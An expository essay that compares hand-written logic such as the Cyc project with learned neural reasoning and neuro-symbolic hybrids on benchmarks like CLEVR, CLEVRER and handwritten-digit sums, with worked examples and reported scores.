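People who favour built-in logic predict that changing a problem's content will not affect a system's performance as long as the logical form stays the same. A system that can reason about turtles, rabbits and Ferraris should do equally well when a tester replaces them with nonsense words, adds premises of the same form or reverses who loves whom. It should also manage a proof ten times as long if it has enough time and memory. It should fail on subjects for which nobody has written down the facts, or whose facts are full of exceptions. Supporters of learned reasoning predict that a system with broad training will make a reasonable attempt at subjects no one prepared it for, including those full of exceptions, and that its gaps will shrink as training grows. If it fails, it should fail on problems whose form or length is unlike anything in training,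 even when the logic is simple.

Marcus and Belle expect a network combined with a solver to do better than either alone, because the network can handle messy real-world input while the solver keeps the inferences valid. If so, the weak point should be the translation between them. Sutton would expect the hand-written part to help at first but later limit what the system can do, so that a system that relies on learning and search eventually overtakes it.

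## Cyc: logic and common sense written by hand

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s made hand-written rules commercially useful. MYCIN, built at Stanford, used about 500 if-then rules to diagnose blood infections and recommend antibiotics. XCON completed customers' orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, and by one estimate saved the company $40 million a year. Neither was useful outside its specialty, and such programs could not detect when a question fell outside it. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat liked to tell of a medical program that diagnosed his rusty car with measles after he described its reddish spots. The program had no rule saying that cars can't get measles, because no doctor would think to write one. Lenat concluded that expert systems lacked common sense, and in 1984 he founded the Cyc project (from "encyclopedia") to write it down.

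### What people wrote into Cyc

Lenat planned to have people write rules only until Cyc knew enough to learn by reading. He had already built two programs that discovered concepts for themselves, and both had run out of new ideas. Lenat (1995) concluded that "learning occurs at the fringe of what one already knows", so a program that starts with almost no knowledge will learn very little. His team would therefore "prime the pump" with a million hand-written axioms. Cyc would resemble Turing's child machine, but with much of its knowledge supplied at the start.

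The original plan, according to *Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016), was to encode 400 sample articles from a desk encyclopedia, along with everything a reader would already need to know to understand them. Encoding this background knowledge became the main work. To find it, Cyc's staff looked at ordinary sentences and asked what the writer had taken for granted. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of someone leading a horse into a barn while "its head" is still wet. Readers know the wet head is the horse's because horses have heads and barns don't. If the sentence mentions a wet roof instead, they know the roof is the barn's.

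The staff then made each fact as general as they could without making it false. "Horses have heads" became "animals have heads". Some generalisations saved a lot of work. Recording that no moose is a mouse, no mouse is a trout and so on for the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing would have taken tens of millions of rules. The staff instead connected Cyc to the standard biological classification and added one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other.

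They wrote all this in a formal language called CycL. It had to be precise about differences that English hides. "Every Swede has a king" and "every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but all Swedes share one king and they do not all share one mother. If *s* stands for any Swede, logic separates the two claims by the order of its quantifiers, the symbols for "there is" (∃) and "for every" (∀):

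$$\exists k\,\forall s\;\text{king}(k,s) \qquad\qquad \forall s\,\exists m\;\text{mother}(m,s)$$

The formula on the left means that one king *k* is king of every Swede. The one on the right means that each Swede has a mother *m*, who may be different for different Swedes. CycL is also a higher-order logic, which means that its statements can be about relations and other statements. People need this to express sentences like "Ukraine hopes that the US believes that Russia plans to attack".

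Almost every rule in Cyc is true only by default. For example, teachers mostly sit at work, but gym teachers are an exception, and a particular gym teacher may be an exception to that. Default rules let Cyc handle exceptions that ordinary deduction handles poorly, such as a flat battery or a stolen engine, but someone still has to write the exceptions down.

Because defaults can conflict, Cyc collects arguments for and against each possible answer and uses further rules to choose between them. Suppose Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, which is an argument that Fred does. In Lenat and Marcus's example, most residents of Vitoria speak Basque at home, which is an argument that he speaks Basque. Cyc chooses the second argument because it is more specific.

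Other conflicts arise because people say things that are true only in a certain setting. Cyc's developers divided its assertions among contexts, which they called microtheories. In the *Star Wars* context Cyc can name several Jedi, and in the real-world context it answers that there are none, without contradiction. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts for different periods, places, activities and systems of belief. Contexts also keep assertions short, since a rule in the context for 2023 does not need to begin with "in the year 2023".

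### From a first step to a smile

Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc reasons with a small example. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling?

The description of the situation, A0, says that there is a person *p*, a daughter *d* of *p*, and an event *e* in which *d* walks. It adds that *p* sees *e* and that *d* has never walked before. Six common-sense rules connect this to the question:

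- A1. Parents love their children.
- A2. People are happy to learn that a loved one has achieved something important.
- A3. Happy events make people smile.
- A4. A person's first step is an important achievement.
- A5. Anyone who sees an event knows who is doing what.
- A6. Daughters are children of their parents.

Each rule has a version in logic. A1, for instance, becomes

$$\forall x\,\forall y\;\big(\text{person}(x) \wedge \text{parent}(x,y) \Rightarrow \text{loves}(x,y)\big)$$

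which means that whenever a person *x* is a parent of some *y*, *x* loves *y*. The program now assumes the opposite of what it hopes to show, namely that *p* is not smiling during *e*, and looks for a contradiction. Lenat and Marcus spell out the first two steps below, and the others complete the argument:

1. People love their daughters (from A6 and A1).
2. *p* loves *d* (from step 1 and A0).
3. *p* knows that *d* is walking (from A5 and A0).
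4. *d*'s walk is an important achievement, because it is her first (from A4 and A0).
5. The event makes *p* happy (from A2 and steps 2, 3 and 4).
6. *p* is smiling during the event (from A3 and step 5).
7. This contradicts the assumption that *p* is not smiling, so the assumption is false.

If a user asks why, Cyc can present the steps as the explanation. The English versions of the rules leave out some details that a person has to think of and write into the logical versions. For example, A3 has to specify in logic that the smile comes during the event and not a week later.

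The inferences are sound, but doubts about the defaults add up. A6 is true by definition. If the other five rules each held 95% of the time, independently of one another, all five would hold in about 77% of cases. Lenat and Marcus call the smile "extremely likely", which would require more reliable rules. This matters because Cyc's arguments are often a hundred steps long. Cyc's protection is that it may find a better argument for the opposite conclusion. If the parent is watching at a funeral, a rule about how people behave at funerals could outweigh A3, if someone has written one.

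### The general reasoner that did no work

The example uses six rules, whereas Cyc has tens of millions, and the number of possible inferences grows explosively with each step. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning from everything in Cyc could produce tens of billions of new conclusions. Most designers of symbolic systems avoid this by using a simpler language, such as a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between pairs of things. Programs can search such a graph quickly, but it cannot express the difference between having a king and having a mother. Cyc's developers kept the richer language and spent years looking for a fast, general way to reason in it. Lenat and Marcus call this search a trap because such a method probably doesn't exist.

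They addressed this by separating what Cyc's knowledge base contains from how Cyc reasons with it. People write each assertion once, in CycL. Cyc then stores copies in other forms, each suited to a reasoner that is fast on one kind of problem. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

One of Cyc's special reasoners handles relations that carry over from link to link, such as one thing being located in another. To work out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a theorem prover would have to go from Austin to Texas, then to the United States, North America, the Earth, the Solar System and finally the galaxy. The special reasoner works out all such pairs in advance. These seven places have six direct links but 21 pairs in which one place contains the other. Storing every pair takes more memory, but the reasoner can then answer by looking up a single entry. Other reasoners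 are narrower. One solves sets of linear equations, one applies the quadratic formula, and one balances chemical equations.

Cyc runs the fastest reasoner that can make progress on a question, then chooses again from all of them for what remains, until it has an answer or runs out of time. The developers kept a general theorem prover as a last resort, since in principle it could work on anything written in CycL. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Lenat wrote that his team had noticed the theorem prover timing out on more than a million queries in a row, and when they looked further back, they found that this had been happening for decades. About ten years before the paper, they "quietly turned the general theorem prover off", and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

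The theorem prover might have solved easier problems, since it received only those that every other reasoner had failed to solve, but the footnote does show that its generality was of no practical use to Cyc. Cyc's rules of inference were very general, but they didn't determine which step to take next, and in a knowledge base of that size, choosing the step was nearly all of the difficulty. The 1,100 reasoners are mostly search control, written by hand for one kind of problem at a time.

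Some of these reasoners are useful in many fields. The one that places Austin in the Milky Way can also work for ancestors or the parts of a machine. But when Cyc was too slow in a new application, its developers showed its chain of reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided such laborious steps, and often wrote a new reasoner from the answers. In the chemical case, they added a special notation as well as an algorithm. Builders of expert systems had worked in much the same way, interviewing specialists and turning their answers into code, and Lenat had founded Cyc to escape the limits of those systems.

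Cyc's knowledge seems to have carried over to new fields better than its methods of reasoning did. Lenat said in 2019 that the staff had added 120,000 assertions, about 0.5% of the knowledge base, for a project with the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital. Cyc already had 95% of the assertions it used to answer the clinic's questions. No expert system could offer that kind of reuse. But 120,000 assertions is a lot to write for one customer, even though each may contain much less information than one of MYCIN's 500 rules.

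### Four decades of predictions

In *CYC*, a 1997 critique, the philosopher Copeland puts the project's initial budget at $50 million and calls the project the most severe test yet of the hypothesis that intelligence consists in manipulating symbols. He examines how Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha dealt with causality, what stays the same when something changes, and reasoning from inconsistent beliefs, and he finds their solutions disappointing.

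Lenat planned for the work to take ten years. In 1995 he reported that his team had spent a person-century on it and had written about a million axioms. He had meant that number to be enough for Cyc to start learning on its own by reading, but it still did not. In 2001 he predicted that volunteers on the internet would help it reach 100 million assertions by 2007. Liu's *Cyc*, a highly critical history published in 2025, puts the total after forty years at 30 million and the cost at $200 million. Lenat and Marcus put the labour at 2,000 person-years.

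On those figures each assertion cost about $7 and took about eight minutes of someone's time. That is cheap, and $200 million is a modest sum by the standards of AI companies today. The larger problem was that the work did not speed up as Lenat had expected. Software helped to generalise new rules and find contradictions, but in 2023 people were still checking every axiom by hand before it went in. Cycorp, the company Lenat had formed to continue the project, tried larger teams and generally found that total output fell, because the work became less coherent. Sutton's case for learning depends on methods that keep improving as computers become cheaper, and the output of Cyc's small team could not grow in that way.

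Lenat's main reason for writing common sense down, as he argued in 1995, was that statistics could not settle what "pen" means in a sentence about a box and a pen, or whom a pronoun refers to in a sentence about police and demonstrators. A program first needed to know something about pens and police. Other researchers later made a test of pronouns like these, the Winograd schema challenge. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) reports that programs now do well on it without any explicit store of common sense, and takes this as a sign that the test failed to measure what it was designed to measure. Perhaps it did, but the result still refutes the claim that only hand-written knowledge could resolve such sentences.

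The 2023 paper has dated in a similar way. In it, Lenat and Marcus criticised ChatGPT for failing to say whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. They explained that people rarely write such things down because everybody already knows them. Current language models answer such questions easily, so training on text evidently teaches them a great deal that the text never states.

Cyc's own abilities are much harder to judge, because Cycorp never published results on standard public tests. Davis, who works on common-sense reasoning and is sympathetic to the aim, explained in 2016 why outsiders could not easily evaluate Cyc themselves. It had no particular task on which they could check its performance, as they can with Google Translate. Nearly all its assertions were presumably true, since people had written them with care. The important question was how much of common sense they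 covered, and nobody has a list of common sense to compare them with. Davis also wanted evidence that Cyc could avoid being distracted by irrelevant rules, which he thought was probably harder than having enough rules. Bar-Hillel had raised a similar question with McCarthy in the 1950s. Davis called the number of published examples of what Cyc could do "astonishingly small". Most of them combined simple facts about categories, such as that dogs are animals, with limits on what a word can apply to.

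Cycorp did test Cyc internally. Jarrold's *Validation of Intelligence in Large Rule-Based Systems with Common Sense* describes a testing system the company was developing in 2001, which included challenge problems and checks that new material had not broken old abilities. Such tests help developers find faults but don't let anyone else compare Cyc with an alternative. Davis reported that most AI researchers, including many who worked on representing knowledge, regarded Cyc as an elaborate failure. When they needed facts about the world for their own programs, they used Wikipedia or other free sources.

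### The case for Cyc

Cyc's admirers concede some of this. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), a tribute written after Lenat's death, the software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" and adds that he never managed to use it. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, credits Lenat as the first to try really hard to make symbolic AI work.

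The strongest practical argument for Cyc is that people can check its reasoning. It can list every step of each argument it makes, with the source of every fact and rule it used. A language model can also write an explanation, but that explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

Lenat and Marcus describe a medical project in which this was valuable. Patient databases contained many correlations between mutations and illnesses, most of them probably accidental. Cyc took a correlation and searched for a chain of causes that could explain it. In one case, the mutation lay next to a gene whose protein could speed up a reaction, and about ten steps later the effect interfered with the normal breakdown of bone, which explained the patient's early osteoporosis. The chain also implied that the patient should have slightly raised levels of a form of vitamin D, which researchers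 could check in the database. Starting from a known correlation was vastly faster than asking Cyc to propose causes unprompted, because the statistics in effect supplied the search control that Cyc lacked. Lenat and Marcus do not report how many of the explanations turned out to be right.

Customers also supported the project for thirty years, so Davis thought they must have been reasonably satisfied, though he could not tell what they were using it for. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described Cyc as ready for wider commercial use and reported that it helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. The known uses of this kind mostly involved finding and combining information in databases, and ordinary software can do much of that. The contracts therefore show that Cyc was useful, but not that its common sense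 was the reason.

By 2023 Lenat no longer presented Cyc as sufficient by itself. He and Marcus proposed combining it with language models. Cyc could check a model's statements and reject those that conflict with its knowledge, or generate billions of common-sense statements for training future models. A model, in turn, could translate English into CycL so that Cyc's knowledge base would grow much faster. They tested GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, on translating a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The result looked nearly right at first, but it had the date doing the touching, used the wrong names for several relations, and left out "you". Later models are much better at writing formal languages, and Lenat and Marcus thought that even a garbled translation might give Cyc a useful start. Still, Lenat had originally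 planned for hand-written knowledge to enable Cyc to read, and forty years later he was proposing to get much of that ability from a system that had acquired it by training.

Other researchers still want something like Cyc. Chaudhri and colleagues, whose 2025 paper followed a workshop of more than 50 people, observe that neural networks, software agents and knowledge graphs have made great progress on many of the jobs Lenat intended for Cyc, including translation and understanding speech. But they think AI still lacks a trusted body of knowledge that people can inspect, which would be useful to robots that plan their actions and to programs that check facts. One of their arguments, that people easily beat chatbots at basic arithmetic, rests on a 2023 study and is out of date. Their argument about verification is better, because even when a model usually gets the facts right, its users can't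 tell when it is wrong.

A nonprofit foundation would run the proposed successor to Cyc and release it under an open licence, since Cycorp had made only a small part of Cyc freely available. Engineers could install separate modules of knowledge as easily as any other software package, and contributors could use several formal languages instead of agreeing on one. Language models would draft much of the material for people to check. The collection would be organised around specific tasks so that users could find out whether the knowledge helped.

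## Questions about colliding objects: a logic engine against a trained network

Cyc's developers wrote both its facts about the world and its methods of reasoning by hand. In the late 2010s, researchers at MIT, IBM and other institutions built neuro-symbolic systems in which a neural network learned to recognise what was in a picture, and people wrote only a small program to reason about it. Unlike Cyc, these systems were tested on standard public benchmarks, as were neural networks with no logic engine.

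### Turning a question into a program

CLEVR is a 2017 collection of computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders, with questions about them. A typical question is whether the red object to the left of the green cube has the same shape as the purple matte object. The shapes are easy to recognise, so most of the difficulty is in combining the steps needed to answer.

Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, describe a system that answers in three steps:

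1. It detects the objects. One network draws a box around each object, and another converts the contents of each box into a list of numbers.
2. It translates the question into a program. A third network writes the program, using operations that people defined in advance. For the question above, the program finds the green cube, then the objects to its left, then the red one among them. It also finds the purple matte object and compares the two shapes.
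3. It runs the program. A hand-written executor performs the operations in order and returns the answer.

The executor works with probabilities because object recognition is never certain. In a picture of four objects, a search for a green cube might return one probability per object, such as 0.02, 0.97, 0.01 and 0.03 (invented numbers), and the next operation takes that list as its input.

People define what it means to filter, count or compare, while the system learns what "red" and "cube" look like from questions and their correct answers. The translator receives a reward of 1 if its program leads to the right answer and 0 otherwise. The error in the answer also passes back through the executor to correct the network that describes the objects. Training starts with short questions about pictures of at most three objects, so the system learns colours and shapes before relations such as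 "left of".

After training on 5,000 of CLEVR's 70,000 training images (about 7%), the system answered 98.9% of the questions correctly. People scored 92.6%. MAC and TbD, two systems that carried out the reasoning steps inside neural networks, did equally well when trained on all the images, but scored only 67.3% and 54.2% when trained on a tenth of them. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to the executor. Because people had already programmed how to carry out each instruction, the networks did not have to learn counting or comparison from examples.

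The system also handled larger scenes and longer questions. After learning from simple questions and pictures with fewer than six objects, it scored 98.8% on the full range, against 91.9% for TbD. But the researchers had already trained the translator on the full range of questions, so this result concerns recognition and execution, not translation. The system also needed extra help with objects, because its detector had trained on 4,000 images with labelled object positions. On photographs of everyday scenes, it did only about as well as ordinary networks.

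### What would have happened otherwise

*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) replaced the pictures with 20,000 five-second videos in which similar objects slide across a table and collide. Its roughly 300,000 questions are of four types. Descriptive questions ask what is in the video, explanatory ones ask what caused an event, predictive ones ask what will happen next, and counterfactual ones ask what would happen if an object were missing. Counterfactual questions are the hardest, because removing an object can change everything that follows. If a sphere knocks a cube aside, then without the sphere the cube may slide on and hit a cylinder that it never touches in the video.

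Each counterfactual question lists up to four events, and a system gets credit only if it judges all of them correctly. Random guessing scores about 10%.

Yi and colleagues built a hybrid called NS-DR (Neuro-Symbolic Dynamic Reasoning). It has the same three parts as the Concept Learner, plus a neural network that predicts how objects move. To answer how many metal objects are moving when the video ends, its program starts with all the objects, keeps the metal ones, keeps those moving at the end, and counts them. For a counterfactual question, the motion network predicts how the remaining objects would move with one object removed, and the executor looks for collisions in that prediction.

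Susskind, Arden and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, point out that NS-DR's executor has no learned part and works much like the interpreter of a programming language. Errors cannot pass back through it to correct the vision network, so people had to label the training material by supplying the outlines and attributes of objects in 4,000 frames, records of collisions, and programs for 1,000 questions.

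NS-DR scored 42.2% on counterfactual questions, while the best neural network that Yi and colleagues tested scored 25.1%. They attributed NS-DR's remaining weakness to its motion network, whose predictions became unreliable over long time spans. The executor then based its answers on predicted collisions that would never have happened.

A second hybrid supports this diagnosis. *Grounding Physical Concepts of Objects and Events Through Dynamic Visual Reasoning* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) presented the Dynamic Concept Learner (DCL), which learned about attributes and collisions from the answers to questions, without separate labels for them. It scored 46.5%, and 46.9% when the researchers added the labels, so the lack of labels barely lowered its score. DCL also used a learned motion network, which predicted one frame at a time and used each prediction as input for the next, so a small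 early error could grow into a missed collision.

### One network for the whole job

Google DeepMind's Aloe scored 75.6% on the same counterfactual questions and beat both hybrids on the other three types as well. In *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning*, Ding, Hill and colleagues (2020) describe how a network trained without labels divides each frame into objects and represents each one as a list of numbers. A transformer then processes the objects from all the frames together with the words of the question, and produces an answer. During training, the researchers hid some of the objects and had the transformer fill them in from the rest, which encouraged it to learn how things move. Aloe has no program language, executor or separate model of motion, and the only labels it needed were the correct answers.

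The researchers then replaced or removed parts of Aloe to see what each contributed. Replacing the objects with ordinary image features lowered the counterfactual score to 32.4%, below both hybrids. Replacing the transformer with a simpler network lowered it to 9.9%, no better than guessing. Without the hidden-object training, the score was 68.7%.

Aloe's designers therefore built in substantial assumptions, namely that a scene consists of objects and that any object in any frame might matter to any other. But they built in nothing about collisions, causes or what removing an object means. In that respect, Aloe's built-in assumptions resemble AlphaZero's tree search.

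### Hidden objects and blicket machines

The DeepMind researchers tested this flexibility on CATER, a set of videos in which objects move and cover one another. The system has to say which of 36 squares contains a particular object at the end, even if that object is hidden. Ding and colleagues explain that NS-DR would need an entirely new symbolic module for this. Someone would have to replace its rules for collisions and removed objects with rules for hidden objects and positions on a grid. The vision network would also have to supply its data in a new format.

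Aloe's design needed no such changes. With a fixed camera, Aloe found the right square 74.0% of the time, about as often as OPNet, a system designed for tracking objects, which scored 74.8% and used extra labels. With a moving camera, Aloe scored 59.7%, against 38.6% for the best earlier result. The researchers had to retrain Aloe, however, and the best scores needed an extra penalty for choosing a square far from the right one. The design carried over to the new task, but the network that had learned about collisions could not track hidden objects.

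A third test, ACRE, is closer to pure logic. It borrows from experiments with children in which a machine lights up if at least one of the objects on it is a "blicket". A system sees six pictures of objects on the machine and must say whether a new combination will light it, won't light it, or could do either. On problems that differed systematically from those in training, Aloe scored 93.9% and the best neuro-symbolic system, NS-OPT, scored 67.4%.

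Aloe and NS-OPT were each better at a different kind of inference, which the overall scores don't show. If the machine lights up with objects A and B on it, and also with B alone, A may or may not be a blicket. Aloe got 94.5% of such problems right and NS-OPT only 16.1%, so built-in symbolic reasoning did not ensure that a system would recognise when the evidence was insufficient. If the machine lights up with A and B but not with B alone, A must be a blicket, by the same kind of step as in resolution. On problems that required combining evidence in this way, NS-OPT scored 88.4% and Aloe 71.2%.

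The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that the hybrids have the advantage of a different kind of reuse, because their parts can work separately. Chen and colleagues used DCL's trained knowledge of objects and events to find the moment of a described collision in a video, and had to train only a new translator for the descriptions. DCL was off by 4.5 frames on average, compared with 37.5 for a conventional system.

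### Writing in the laws of motion

If the learned motion network was the hybrids' weak point, a physics simulator could replace it. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2021) made this change in *Dynamic Visual Reasoning by Learning Differentiable Physics Models from Video and Language*. (This is Mingyu Ding of MIT; David Ding led the work on Aloe.) Their system, VRDP, contains a hand-written simulator with equations for friction, air resistance and collisions. For each video, it adjusts the objects' masses, speeds and bounciness until the simulated paths match the observed ones. To answer a counterfactual question about what would happen without a particular object, it removes that object and reruns the simulation.

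For a head-on collision, the simulator's rule for the change in the first object's velocity comes to

$$\Delta v_1 = -(1 + r_1 r_2)\,\frac{m_2}{m_1 + m_2}\,(v_1 - v_2)$$

where *m* is mass, *v* is velocity and *r* is bounciness, from 0 to 1. Suppose a perfectly bouncy object moving at 1 metre per second hits a stationary one of the same mass. Its velocity changes by −2 × ½ × 1 = −1, so it stops. If the stationary object is five times as heavy, the change is −2 × ⅚ × 1, or about −1.67, so the first object bounces back at 0.67 metres per second.

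The best version of VRDP scored 84.3% on counterfactual questions. The paper reports an 11.5% improvement over Aloe, which is a relative figure; the difference is 8.7 percentage points. How much of an advantage VRDP had depended on the labels:

| System | Labels besides correct answers | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NS-DR | Objects, attributes, collisions, programs | 88.1% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 42.2% |
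| DCL | Objects, programs | 90.7% | 82.8% | 82.0% | 46.5% |
| Aloe | None | 94.0% | 96.0% | 87.5% | 75.6% |
| VRDP, fewest labels | Programs | 89.8% | 82.4% | 83.8% | 75.7% |
| VRDP, more labels | Objects, programs | 91.5% | 85.2% | 89.2% | 80.7% |
| VRDP, most labels | Objects, attributes, programs | 93.4% | 91.9% | 91.4% | 84.3% |

With the fewest labels, VRDP only tied with Aloe on counterfactual questions and did worse on the other three types. Even the best version of VRDP scored lower than Aloe on explanatory questions, which are about collisions that the video shows. Physics helped most when the system had to work out events that the video did not show.

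The equations were not enough by themselves, either. VRDP also needed a staged fitting procedure, which people also designed. When it fitted all the physical quantities at once, it scored 49.6% on counterfactual questions, hardly better than DCL. Its score rose to 74.1% when it first estimated each object's starting position and speed from the frames before any collision, and to 84.3% when it then fitted the masses and bounciness over gradually longer stretches of video.

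VRDP's clearest advantage was that it needed less data. With 20% of the training set, it did about as well as other systems did with 80%. Aloe's counterfactual score fell to 37% when it had only half the labelled data. The MIT researchers also gave both systems 25 videos with questions about what would happen if an object were much heavier, a word that CLEVRER never uses. VRDP then answered 75.6% of new questions of this kind correctly, and Aloe 26.7%. The test used only 50 videos, and it suited VRDP because its simulator already had a number for each object's mass. VRDP had to learn only which number the new word referred to. A new word for something the simulator leaves out, such as magnetism, would have required new equations.

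Hand-written logic has continued to do well on CLEVRER itself. *Think before You Simulate* (2025) reports state-of-the-art results on all four question types for another hybrid, whose designers wrote its rules as logic programs.

### General models and borrowed simulators

In 2026 two papers from the same group at Tsinghua University tested general multimodal models, which take in images or video as well as text, on 1,000 CLEVRER videos. None of the models had been fine-tuned for the test. *PhysMind* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports counterfactual scores of 51.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 25.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15.6% for the older GPT-4o. GPT-5.5 scored higher than NS-DR and DCL, which were built for this kind of question, but well below Aloe and VRDP. The comparison is rough, because the earlier systems answered a different set of questions and the OpenAI models received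 only eight frames of each video. Both companies have since released stronger models.

Poor perception does not seem to be the whole explanation. *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) treats descriptive and explanatory questions as tests of perception and predictive ones as tests of physics. GPT-5.5 scored 77.2% on explanatory questions and 85.7% on predictive ones, so its main difficulty was with counterfactual questions, which alter the scene. A model can often make a prediction by extending motion that is already visible, but a counterfactual answer may depend on a collision that the video does not show.

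Training on the specific task still helps a great deal. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026) found that a small model fine-tuned on CLEVRER judged 90.6% of individual answers correctly across all four question types, without writing intermediate steps. Versions trained to write a chain of reasoning before answering scored between 73.9% and 87.0%. Scoring individual answers is more lenient than scoring whole questions, since a model can misjudge one option and still get credit for the others.

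Yang and colleagues' own system, PhysMind, lets a general model use a hand-written physics program. Gemini 3 Flash scored 16.6% on counterfactual questions without PhysMind and 70.6% with it. In a smaller trial, the model's score fell from 71.9% to 16.2% when the researchers gave it the objects' recorded paths but did not let it run the simulation. The model evidently could not work out the altered collisions itself, even with accurate descriptions of the original ones.

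Of 117 remaining errors that the researchers examined, 92% arose while PhysMind was reconstructing the scene from the video for the simulator, for example when it merged two objects or mistimed a collision. One would expect a hybrid to be weakest at this step.

PhysMind is also narrower than its use of a general model suggests. The only change it can make to a scene is to remove an object, which is the change CLEVRER's counterfactual questions require. Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025), who support hybrids, concede in *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* that many hybrid systems depend on a fixed set of operations and that researchers have built them in isolation for particular domains. One remedy they discuss is to have a language model write the programs and introduce new concepts as questions require them.

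The second Tsinghua system goes some way in this direction. In *Asking the World*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a general model a simulator that also covers cloth, ropes, fluids and soft objects, and let the model decide what to simulate and how. The system scored 75.2% on CLEVRER's counterfactual questions, nearly 24 points more than GPT-5.5. On ContPhy, a test about fluids, cloth and other materials, it beat GPT-5.5 overall by 70.6% to 67.0%, again without further training. But it scored only 63.0% on ContPhy's counterfactual questions, below the 69.5% GPT-5.5 scored without a simulator.

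## Handwritten sums and Sudoku: training a network through a logic layer

Some hybrids, like the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, pass errors back through hand-written rules to a neural network. The rules stay fixed, and the network uses the correct final answers to learn what the rules' symbols refer to, such as which pen strokes make a 3. Researchers call this symbol grounding.

### Learning to read digits from their sums

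*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) added neural networks to ProbLog, a logic programming language that attaches probabilities to facts. Its simplest task uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each training example consists of two images and the sum of their digits, without labels for the individual digits. A programmer supplies the rule that if the first image shows *x* and the second shows *y*, the answer is *x* + *y*.

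The network looks at one image at a time and gives a probability to each digit from 0 to 9. To find the probability of an answer, the logic layer adds up the probabilities of all the pairs of digits that produce it. Four pairs add up to 3, so

$$P(\text{sum}=3) = p_1(0)\,p_2(3) + p_1(1)\,p_2(2) + p_1(2)\,p_2(1) + p_1(3)\,p_2(0)$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the network's probabilities for the two images.

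Suppose the network gives the first image a 0.6 chance of being a 1, 0.3 of being a 2 and 0.1 of being a 7. It gives the second a 0.5 chance of being a 2, 0.4 of being a 1 and 0.1 of being an 8. The probability that the digits add up to 3 is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.42. If 3 is the right answer, training adjusts the network to raise this probability. Adding 0.01 to the chance that the first image is a 1 raises it by 0.005, adding 0.01 to the chance of a 2 raises it by 0.004, and raising the chance of a 7 adds nothing. Training therefore moves the network away from 7 and towards 1 and 2, with a slight preference for 1. One example can't settle whether the image is a 1 or a 2, but the same network also has to fit thousands of other sums.

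For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary network to look at both images and choose among the 19 possible sums. It learned more slowly than DeepProbLog and ended up less accurate. Processing the two images separately helped the ordinary network, but it still did worse than DeepProbLog. After the researchers made a small change to the program, DeepProbLog could also add three-digit numbers, even though it had trained only on single digits. Its accuracy fell somewhat because it had to read six digits instead of two.

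Supporters of built-in logic predict this kind of generality. But the researchers wrote in how place value works, so the system did not discover for itself how to add longer numbers. In another task, they wrote a sorting procedure, and the network had to learn only whether to swap two neighbouring numbers. After training on lists of two numbers, the system sorted lists of 64 without a mistake.

### The cost of counting every reading

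Two digits have 100 possible readings, two three-digit numbers have a million, and each further digit in both numbers multiplies the total by 100. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* notes that adding up the probabilities of all the readings that satisfy a set of rules is #P-complete in general. This makes it one of the hardest counting problems of its kind, and no known method always avoids exponential growth.

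DeepProbLog reduces the work by compiling the rules into a diagram in which it calculates each shared part only once. The reduction depends on the problem. Someone who adds two three-digit numbers column by column has to remember only the carry, so a few hundred multiplications could in principle replace the million. Rules that connect every symbol with many others have fewer shared parts. In the sorting task, a list of two numbers needs one decision about swapping and a list of six needs fifteen, which allows 32,768 patterns of swaps. Training took 11 seconds with lists of two and 245 seconds with lists of six.

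One method, abductive learning, avoids the full sum by finding the reading closest to the network's guess that would give the right answer and training the network on that reading alone. This can be faster, but training is more likely to get stuck on a poor solution.

### Learning the rules of Sudoku

To use DeepProbLog, someone must already know the rule. In *SATNet*, Wang, Donti and colleagues (2019) instead built in a general constraint solver that learns the rules from examples. *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (2021) places SATNet between systems that can pass errors back but have fixed rules, and systems that learn rules but cannot pass errors back.

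In Sudoku, the player fills a 9×9 grid so that each row, column and 3×3 block contains every digit from 1 to 9. A solver treats the grid as 729 statements, each true or false, such as "the top left cell contains a 7". It also needs clauses, which are lists of statements where at least one must be true, such as "the top left cell is not a 7, or the cell beside it is not a 7". The solver tries to mark the 729 statements true or false in a way that satisfies as many clauses as possible.

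People normally write the clauses. In SATNet they are adjustable numbers, one for each statement in each clause, which fix whether the statement counts there as true, as false or hardly at all. Training has to know how a slight change in one of these numbers would affect the answer. A statement that can only be true or false either flips or stays the same, so SATNet represents each statement as an arrow that can turn gradually. Another arrow stands for "true", and the probability that a statement is true depends on the angle *θ* between the two:

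$$P(\text{true}) = 1 - \frac{\theta}{180^\circ}$$

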